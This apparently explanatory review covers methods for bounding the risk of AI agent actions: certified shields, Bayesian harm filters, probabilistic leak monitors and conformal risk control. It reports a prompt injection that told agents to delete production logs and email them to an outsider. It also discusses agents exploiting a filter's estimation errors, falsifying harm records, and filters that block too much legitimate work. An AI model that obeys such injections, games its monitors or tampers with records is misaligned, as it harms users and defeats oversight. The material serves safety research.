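Baheri and Wei's algorithm for choosing the permitted actions starts by allowing all of them. As long as the certificate exceeds the risk budget, the algorithm forbids one action in one state and recalculates. It favours forbidding actions whose removal reduces risk the most relative to how often a goal-directed agent would use them. Without this weighting, it might meet the budget by trapping the agent at its starting point. The algorithm is also designed to keep the goal reachable. It always finds a shield that meets the budget, because an agent that can only halt causes no harm, but it doesn't always find the least restrictive one.

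Using the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it is legitimate here because the confidence statement concerns only the uncertainty sets. If those sets contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for all possible shields at once.

### A test with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a small grid, where they could calculate the true risk. The agent must cross the 7 × 7 grid from corner to corner within 16 moves while avoiding an unsafe 3 × 3 block in the middle. Each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst possible agent reaches the unsafe block almost every time.

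The researchers drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sample sizes and built a shield from each one, with a risk budget of 10% and a confidence of 95%.

| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk | Datasets in which the certificate held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

The certificates held in every case, but they greatly overstated the risk. With 12,000 episodes, the average certified risk was about nine times the true worst case. The true risk rose with more data because tighter uncertainty sets let the algorithm forbid fewer actions while staying within the budget.

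Fixing the sample size in advance also made the shields more restrictive, because any surplus records had to be discarded. One shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the records. More data help, but in theory the guaranteed improvement scales only with the square root of the number of episodes, and only if the logs cover all the relevant states and actions.

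### Why treating estimates as exact failed

The second test used a simulated file system with a protected production directory. The agent had to read files to obtain confirmation and then make a change in production. It could cause harm either by giving itself write access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The researchers logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. They built five shields from the logs and tested each against an agent that picks the most dangerous permitted actions.

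| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with the most dangerous agent | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid any pair seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The logs contained no harm, so the shield that treated estimated probabilities as exact gave every unseen hazard a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk and blocked nothing. The certificate for the agent whose behavior was logged was correct for that agent, but didn't apply to one that behaved differently.

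Baheri and Wei's method allows any probability for each listed outcome of an action that never appears in the logs, so it blocks the action if one of those outcomes is dangerous. Protection against unseen hazards therefore depends on the engineers' list rather than the data, and the guarantee no longer holds if they leave out a possible outcome. Because the certified risk here is zero, the shield works much like a classical shield in this sandbox, which makes the grid the better test of the probabilistic part.

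The researchers then tested seven agents with the same shield, without refitting it: the scripted agent, and three small open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with each model run at two temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks its words). Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, a file contained a prompt injection with instructions to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. The table shows the four agents without added randomness.

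| Agent | Unsafe episodes: no shield / shield | Successful episodes: no shield / shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% / 0% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% / 0% | 3.3% / 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% / 0% | 55.3% / 55.3% |

None of the seven agents caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes with the shield. The largest model was unsafe only under attack. The injection succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts without the shield but never with it, because the shield blocked the deletion. The middle model did better with the shield. It tended to give itself write access too early, and when the shield blocked this, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

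These models are far weaker than the agents that companies now deploy, and each only had to name one of six actions at a time. The theorem doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, but a stronger agent with a general command line would have more ways to cause effects that four yes-or-no facts don't record.

An engineer can use logs to detect some missing facts. If the chosen facts are sufficient, the probabilities of the next state shouldn't depend on the state before the current one. Baheri and Wei found no such dependence in the sandbox. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, they found dependence in four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data. But passing this test doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient. An engineer can instead allow for some error. If the true probabilities vary with the history by at most η (in the same measure as β), the certificate rises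 by at most Tη/2, which is five percentage points for η = 0.01 and ten actions.

### Predicting the risk of one agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also learns probabilities from logs, but it predicts what a particular agent will do. It describes states by yes-or-no facts, much as Baheri and Wei do, and counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. This gives a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no choice of actions, because the probabilities already reflect how the agent chooses its actions. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

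For example, a household robot might be about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. If the chain gives an 86% probability of staying safe and the threshold is 90%, ProbGuard warns the robot's language model which rule is at risk and why. The model may then turn off the stove, but nothing forces it to.

In simulated household tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the unmonitored agent was unsafe in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. With warnings at the 90% threshold, these figures fell to 14.1% and 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10.4% of tasks.

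ProbGuard formally guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, its predicted probability of staying safe is within a margin ε of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reported results. Even with enough runs, a margin of 0.1 means that when the predicted risk is 2%, the true risk could be 12%.

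The guarantee also applies only to the agent that produced the logs, under similar conditions. A new language model or a prompt injection changes the transition probabilities, and ProbGuard's own warnings may change them too. Baheri and Wei demonstrated this weakness in their sandbox, where the certificate for the logged agent failed for a different agent. ProbGuard can still give useful early warnings, but a low predicted risk doesn't limit what the agent may do next, whereas a shield's certificate covers every action the shield permits.

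### Checks that may fail together

Even an operator with good bounds on how often each safety check fails may not know how often several checks fail together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, by Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, addresses this problem. The paper's monitor tracks the probability that data are sensitive, whereas information-flow systems such as FIDES give data a fixed label.

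Rounding each probability to yes or no can hide a large risk. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending anything about a particular client to an outside service. The agent wants to send text based on two messages, and a classifier gives a 45% probability that the first mentions the client and a 25% probability that the second does. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% would let the agent send the text. But the probability that at least one message mentions the client is 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70%.

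In a longer example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file, and proposes sending the copy to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The copy is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

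If the three events are independent, the redacted version of A is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability for the merged file is then

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may not be independent. The redaction tool might fail only on the kind of sensitive data that A contains, for example, and B might be sensitive only in cases where the redaction works. The following combination matches all three of the original probabilities:

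| Probability | File A | Redaction | File B | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | sensitive | fails | harmless | sensitive |
| 0.2 | sensitive | works | sensitive | sensitive |
| 0.6 | sensitive | works | harmless | harmless |
| 0.1 | harmless | works | harmless | harmless |

The probability that the copy is sensitive is now 0.300, and no other combination gives a higher probability. A monitor that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would stop the agent, but the same monitor would let it continue if it assumed independence.

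The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice and each run has a 10% chance of failing, assuming the failures are independent gives a 1% chance that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true chance may be close to 10%.

### Calculating the worst combination

Finding the worst combination is a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities μ(x) of every combination x of true and false facts, as in the table above. The program is to

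maximize Σ μ(x) over all combinations x in which the outgoing file is sensitive.

The probabilities must add up to 1 and be consistent with the known bounds for each original fact. Combinations that break the rules for copying, merging and redacting get probability zero. The facts need not be independent.

The difficulty is size, since n facts have 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation called a semidefinite relaxation. It keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts being true together, which is 496 numbers for 30 facts, including one constant. The merging rule, for example, becomes

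P(merged) = P(redacted A) + P(B) − P(redacted A and B),

where each term is the probability that the file or files are sensitive. The relaxation also requires that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative average square, which is true of any real set of probabilities.

Every real combination of probabilities satisfies these conditions, so the maximum can't be below the true worst case. It may be too high, because some sets of numbers satisfy the conditions without corresponding to any real combination. If the operator knows that two facts are independent or tend to occur together, adding this to the program may give a tighter bound.

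### What the experiments measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on recorded runs from Intercode and ATBench, two benchmarks of agents that use terminals and other tools. They left out the most complex runs because they needed the exact linear program to provide the correct answers. The monitor was supposed to block a transfer if the exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%.

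The relaxation blocked every transfer it should have, as its soundness implies. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of these transfers on Intercode and 79% to 92% on ATBench. The relaxation took about 0.2 seconds per run on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, while Praline, an earlier system that also allows for dependence, took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On a separate set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software, Praline was faster, taking 0.3 seconds while the relaxation took 1.9.

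The paper also reports a "utility" of 98% to 100% for the relaxation in these tests. Utility here means precision, the share of blocked transfers that were above the threshold, not the share of tasks that agents completed. If nearly every transfer in a test were above the threshold, a monitor that blocked everything would score almost as well.

These runs also used randomly generated classifier bounds and redaction failure rates. The experiments therefore show that the relaxation closely matches the exact worst case on small problems, but not how many real leaks it would prevent or how much work an agent could still do.

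Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When the researchers specified that all the input files on Intercode tended to be sensitive together, the true worst-case risk fell, because the cases in which each file was sensitive overlapped more. At the 20% threshold, only 61% of the transfers that the independence-based simulation blocked had a true risk above 20%, compared with 98% of those the relaxation blocked.

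All of these bounds take the failure rates of the individual checks as given. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't influence those rates, either because the checks use only trusted data or because they are robust to manipulation.

On long tasks, the bound can rise towards 1 even if every individual risk is small. Suppose an agent merges 50 files, each of which is sensitive with probability 2%. If the files are independent, the merged file is sensitive with probability 64%. If all 50 are sensitive in the same 2% of cases, the probability is 2%. If no two files are ever sensitive together, the probabilities add up to 100%, and a monitor with no information about the dependence has to use that bound. The bound in Baheri and Wei's certificate grows more slowly because they assume that each step's risk bound holds whatever happened before, so 50 steps with a risk of at most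 2% each give at most 64%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid that assumption, but their monitor may eventually block every transfer unless the operator can provide some information about how the risks are related.

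## Can Bayesian reasoning bound the risk of an action?

Bayesian reasoning gives each probability model a weight and updates the weights as data arrive, whereas a robust limit treats every model in its uncertainty set alike. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such weights to compute an upper bound on the chance that a proposed action causes harm. An action filter can then block any action whose bound exceeds a cap.

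The paper calls each model a theory, which gives a probability for every possible sequence of observations and a chance of harm for every proposed action. A theory can depend on the agent's whole history, so nobody has to reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, as Baheri and Wei do. Developers don't have to write down a safety rule either, but they do need a data source with information about harm. The paper leaves building that source to future work.

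### Three theories about one deletion

Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After the data D arrive, its posterior weight is proportional to the prior weight times the probability that the theory gave to those data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ).

Suppose the folder agent wants to delete a folder with an unfamiliar clean-up tool, and three theories about the tool remain.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
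|---|---|---|---|
| The tool skips junctions | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| The tool misses a few junctions | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| The tool follows every junction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.054, the average chance of harm. This is a reasonable estimate, but it isn't an upper bound, because the risk is 50% if the third theory is true. The highest chance of harm under any theory would be a safe bound. But among many theories there is nearly always one that predicts disaster, so a filter that used this bound would block almost everything. The filter needs a way to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

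### The bound for independent data

If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the filter can use a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there are enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under the cautious theory. In the example, the third theory is the cautious one, so the bound is 50%.

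The proof is short. With enough independent data, the weight of the true theory approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds the weight of every other theory. Write w* and h* for the true theory's weight and chance of harm, and w and h for those of the cautious theory. Then

w* · h ≥ w · h ≥ w* · h*.

The first step holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*.

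The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the third theory's weight were 0.001, its product would be 0.0005, and the filter would use the second theory's 1% even if the third were true. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since each action depends on what happened before and the environment can change.

### The bound for dependent data

For dependent data, the filter keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the highest chance of harm under any of them. A parameter α between 0 and 1 determines the size of the set. The filter ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

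- With α = 0.2, the filter keeps the second theory, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. It drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The bound is 1%.
- With α = 0.05, it keeps all three theories, and the bound is 50%.

A large α can therefore make the filter less cautious than one that uses the average of 5.4%.

The guarantee requires a small α. Let δ now stand for the chance that the bound fails, so that the confidence is 1 − δ. If

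α < δ · P(τ*),

where P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, at any step or for any proposed action.

This works because the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. Suppose a coin is fair, and the two theories "fair" and "90% heads" start with equal weights. One toss changes the weight of "fair" to 0.357 if it lands heads and to 0.833 if it lands tails. The reciprocals of these weights, 2.8 and 1.2, average 2, the same as at the start. In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ · P(τ*). The filter keeps every theory whose weight is at least α, so it keeps the true one.

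Suppose each of the three theories about the tool started with a prior weight of 1/3, and the operator wants 90% confidence. Then α must be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. The third theory now has a weight of 0.1, so the filter has to keep it, and the only bound that holds with 90% confidence is 50%. The more permissive bound of 1% is not guaranteed.

The bound applies to a single action, but an operator can use it to limit the risk of a whole task. If the filter only allows actions whose bound is at most C, the risk of harm over T actions is at most δ + TC. The δ term covers the chance that the bound fails, and TC covers the chance that an action causes harm even though its risk was at most C. To limit the total risk of 100 deletions to 1%, the operator could choose δ = 0.5% and C = 0.005%. With a prior weight of 1/3, α would then have to be below 0.0017.

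### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a small bandit problem in which the agent's reward conflicts with safety. In each episode, the agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, each described by ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features count toward the reward. An option's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each actual reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected of the best option, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

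Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, so there are few enough theories for the filter to compute every weight exactly. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the filter rejects all ten options. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each filter at several caps on the chance of an explosion.

The filter rejected almost every action when α was small, so there were few explosions but also little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. Reward initially increased with α, but at a cap of 10% it eventually fell because early explosions cut too many episodes short. For intermediate values of α, the filter performed much like one that used the average chance of harm, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The filter designed for independent data was about as restrictive as the one with a small α, although its assumptions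 didn't hold here.

For comparison, the researchers included a filter with access to the hidden list. It nearly eliminated explosions when the cap was low, but they were still common at a cap of 10%. Much of the danger at that cap therefore came from repeatedly allowing a 10% risk, which better knowledge of the probabilities can't fix.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees a confidence of at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values, the bound still held far more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a filter with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

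### Deferring to a mentor

An earlier proposal, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), includes a remedy for overcaution. It describes an idealized agent that is itself pessimistic and so needs no separate filter. The agent ranks its theories by weight and takes them from the top until they cover a share β of its total belief, such as 95%. It then follows the strategy whose worst expected reward across those theories is highest.

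Such an agent would avoid anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a strategy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The agent lets the mentor decide if this estimate exceeds its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic estimate is zero, which means that every option might be disastrous.

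Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event of limited computational complexity, the probability that the agent ever causes it before the mentor has done so is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior weight of a particular theory. According to this theory, the world works exactly as it really does until the event happens, and after that there is never any reward again. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can count against this theory relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the theory in its set, expects nothing from causing the event, and does something else or asks the mentor. If w is one in a thousand, β has to be 0.99999 to keep the probability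 below 1%.

Unlike Baheri and Wei's certificate, this approach does not require anyone to list or describe the event in advance. But the same reasoning applies to harmless new actions, such as using a file format for the first time, so the agent depends on the mentor to try them first.

The mentor's actions also provide evidence. In the folder example, suppose the mentor uses the clean-up tool on two similar folders and loses nothing. Under the third theory, this had a probability of only 25%, so the theory's weight falls from 10% to 2.7%. A filter with α = 0.033 can then drop the theory, and the bound falls from 50% to 1%. But if the theory had been true, the mentor would probably have destroyed live files. A mentor makes the task safer only by knowing something that the agent doesn't, or by having a safer way to find out. Cohen and Hutter's theorem therefore makes an exception for whatever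 the mentor does.

Their performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to limit overcaution in their own filter, but they list the problem as open.

### If the true theory is missing

Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are "60% heads" and "40% heads". The evidence for one over the other then wanders at random, so each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, then falls again. If heads means harm, the filter will sometimes drop the 60% theory and report a bound of 40%, although the true risk is 50%.

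Including more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but leaves less prior weight for it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers all causal models that can be written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which could express every known scientific model. Its prior strongly favours short descriptions. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and each bit halves its prior weight, then 90% confidence in the 2024 bound requires α to be below about 10⁻³⁰². The filter would then have to account for almost every theory that the data had not flatly contradicted.

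Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor makes all the decisions for a while, the weights updated on data from that period can serve as the new prior, which may give the true theory a much larger weight. An operator still doesn't know which theory is true, so the prior weight in the formula is always an assumption.

### Computing the weights

The bandit example had 1,024 theories, but a realistic list would be too long to go through one by one. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate each theory's weight, a technique called amortized inference. Finding the plausible theory that predicts the most harm is even harder, because the filter must repeat the search for each proposed action. A full theory of the world may also be too large to handle, so they suggest working with partial explanations, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong.

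Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the exact posterior weights with more computing power, even without unlimited data. Safety could then improve as AI becomes more powerful. However, neither theorem covers the errors of a network with limited computing power, and the paper lists correcting for them as an open problem.

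### Agents that exploit the estimator's errors

Those errors matter more when an agent searches for actions that the filter will pass. As with prompt-injection detectors, a low error rate gives little protection against an agent that can try many variants of a plan. Searching for high reward under the filter's cap favours plans whose risk the filter underestimates, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Bengio also raises this problem but has no solution yet.

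An agent could also tamper with the records from which the filter learns. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one in which "harm" means that harm has occurred and another in which it means that someone has recorded harm. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data from accurate records can never favour the first over the second. An agent that could delete live files and falsify the log would look safe under the second theory. With a small enough α, the filter very probably keeps both theories for as long as the records are accurate. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the filter can then block the first attempt at tampering, whereas a filter that relied only on the most probable theory might not.

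### LawZero and learned predictors

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Korea Times reports in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that LawZero has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities and is meant to have no goals of its own. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, outlines a design in which a generator proposes hypotheses and a separate estimator estimates their probabilities. One intended use is assessing whether an action proposed by another company's agent would cause harm.

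The 2026 paper on the predictor is LawZero's formal safety case for this design. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. The guardrail relies on predictions that approximate an average over theories, not on the 2024 bound. In the clean-up example, it would therefore work from the 5.4% average, plus any margin for error, rather than from the third theory's 50%.

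The paper's main theorem concerns whether training could produce a predictor that systematically hides danger:

Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. In their illustration, a predictor would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single blind spot in a neural network could cause many such mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because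 training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Neither number can be computed in practice. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they couldn't confirm that the value is correct.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, prompt injection or agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by what really happens, so it leaves out hazards the data don't reveal. According to the paper, many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger risk, and a concrete deployment would need its own argument about the total risk.

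LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the guardrail as under construction.

Other researchers have built filters that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, though without a Bayesian bound. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the risks of actions by agents that operate a computer. It made agents safer, but smaller open models often rated reasonable exploration as high risk and blocked too much. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a compact model on records of agent runs to estimate both the immediate danger and the risk accumulated over the run. *Predictive Safety Guardrails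 Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving such predictions more influence over an agent did not consistently improve safety. Using them to constrain the agent's actions helped with some models and in some environments, but could reduce the number of tasks completed and made the agent much more expensive to run.

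## Can a risk limit be calibrated on past behaviour alone?

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, uses recorded cases to decide how high a risk score to tolerate. The score can be crude, as long as it ranks actions by risk. The method does not require the true theory to be on the filter's list, as the Bayesian bound does, or require engineers to list every state that an action can lead to, as Baheri and Wei's certificate does.

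### Choosing a threshold from logs

Suppose a risk model gives each command of the folder agent a score between 0 and 1, and a filter stops the agent before the first command that scores above a threshold λ. The operator records n tasks in which the agent runs without the filter, for example on disposable copies of real folders. For each threshold, the operator then works out which of these tasks would have lost live files before the filter stepped in. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if task i would have done so and 0 otherwise. The method picks the largest λ for which

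(1 + Σ Lᵢ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is now the risk budget. The extra 1 counts the next task as harmful in advance. With 199 recorded tasks and a budget of 5%, the numerator can be at most 10, so the threshold may allow at most 9 harmful tasks. With 19 recorded tasks it may allow none. With fewer than 19, no threshold passes. The smallest possible budget is 1/(n + 1), so very small budgets need very many records.

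The next task then causes harm with probability at most α, provided that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely. This holds when they are independent draws from one unchanging source. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. With 200 tasks in total, including the new one, λ* is the largest threshold at which at most 10 of them cause harm. The chosen threshold can't be higher than λ*, because the method counted the new task as harmful. A lower threshold never adds harm, so the new task can cause harm only if it also does so at λ*. At most 10 of the 200 tasks do, and the new task is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the probability is at most 10/200, or 5%.

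This 5% is an average over possible sets of records as well as over new tasks, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose. If a threshold has a true risk of 10%, there is a 13.5% chance that none of 19 recorded tasks shows harm at that threshold, and the method would then accept it. Like any cap on the risk of a whole task, the bound can hold even if harm is certain in a rare kind of task.

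Exchangeability also fails if an attacker studies the filter and designs tasks to get past it. The assumption limits the bound to the agent that produced the records, whereas Baheri and Wei's certificate covers any agent behind the shield.

### Conformal Policy Control

An operator who has trained a better strategy usually has records only from the old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use those records to decide how far the new strategy may depart from the old. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the old, safe strategy takes action a in a given situation, and π(a) for the new strategy's probability. The agent follows a compromise in which the probability of each action is proportional to

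min( π(a), β · π₀(a) ).

A small β reproduces the old strategy and a large β the new one. Suppose that under the old strategy the agent deletes 90% of folders with a path check and 10% with a clean-up tool, while under the new one it uses the tool for 80%. With β = 2, the path check gets min(0.2, 1.8) = 0.2 and the tool gets min(0.8, 0.2) = 0.2. These are equal, so the agent uses each method half the time.

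To estimate the risk of a compromise, the method gives each old record a weight w, the action's probability under the compromise divided by its probability under the old strategy. With β = 2, each use of the tool counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. If harm is all or nothing, the compromise passes when

(w_max + Σ wᵢLᵢ) / (w_max + Σ wᵢ) ≤ α,

where w_max is the largest weight that the next action could have. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary formula. Suppose the old strategy made 1,000 deletions and lost live files in 1 of 900 with the path check and 2 of 100 with the tool.

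| β | Deletions that use the tool | Estimated risk, including the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (old strategy) | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 3.85 | 66% | 2.0% |
| 8 (new strategy) | 80% | 2.4% |

With a budget of 2%, the agent may use the tool for about two thirds of its deletions. It can follow the compromise by drawing actions from the new strategy and rejecting some of them. With β = 2, it would keep every path-checked deletion and a quarter of the proposals to use the tool, and draw again after each rejection. This takes extra computation but doesn't require handovers to a person.

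The proof of ordinary conformal risk control assumes that harm never falls as the threshold β rises. This can fail here, because raising β may make a risky action more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifts to a safe action that the new strategy favours even more. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the old strategy, raise β step by step, and stop at the last value before the first failure, even if some higher value would pass.

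This search doesn't guarantee the budget exactly. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms and on average, when one record replaces another. With a 5% budget and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5.95%. The theorem doesn't supply a value for ε, and it assumes exact weights, which the implementation only approximates.

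The old strategy must be within the budget and must have some chance of taking any action that the new one might take. The operator also needs to know the probability that each strategy assigns to an action, and the mix of situations must stay the same.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The records came from three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. With the risk limit set at 20%, the method kept violations at that level while the learner's predictions improved. In some cases they were better than an unrestricted learner's.

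In the other test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed improvements to sequences of 32 symbols, a synthetic stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without the method, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With budgets above 60%, the method slightly outperformed the unrestricted model, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. But a violation here only wastes an evaluation, and an operator worried about deleted databases would want a far smaller budget. Neither test involved an agent that calls tools.

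A third experiment tested only the cautious search, using it to remove doubtful claims from medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo and so limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Stricter filtering can raise this share by removing a true claim, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply directly. The search met every target and kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, often many more.

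### Phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed action based on the current screen and the user's original request. If the score is above the calibrated threshold, another model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or make the agent reconsider. The budget limits the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and carried out.

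On a held-out set of 1,075 cases with a budget of 5%, the agent carried out harmful actions in 2.42% of cases, and the Diagnostician intervened in 10.05%. In a separate comparison of Diagnosticians, the calibrated threshold produced a harm rate of 5.67%, which is over the budget.

Feng and colleagues also wrote a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. The Diagnostician intervened in 19.23% of steps in the harmful tasks and 0.42% in the harmless ones. With CORA, 4.37% of steps in the harmful tasks were harmful and went ahead. The figure was lower, 3.58%, for AutoGLM, the phone agent that CORA builds on, without any safeguard. CORA carried out 79.8% of steps and AutoGLM only 44.4%, which may explain the difference. The paper calls the share of steps carried out the "Goal Achievement Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent finished its tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks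 from another benchmark, CORA completed 8 and AutoGLM 6.

False alarms were much more common on MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, where CORA flagged 76% of the unsafe cases but also 54% of the safe ones.

The formal bound doesn't strictly cover these results. Steps in the same task depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable. Feng and colleagues keep each task's steps together when they divide the data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also wrote the Phone-Harm tasks independently of the calibration data, so the two sets don't come from the same source. Telling an agent to reconsider also changes what it does next, and logs recorded without such interventions don't include that effect.

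### Risk concentrated in one kind of argument

A bound on the risk of whole actions can hide a high risk in one part of them, such as an email's recipient, which untrusted text shouldn't determine. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arguments of tool calls by role, such as content, credentials and "targets", which include recipients and payment accounts. Targets made up about 12% of all arguments in the paper's data. If every violation occurs in a target, a violation rate of 1% across all arguments means a rate of about 8% among targets (1% / 0.12).

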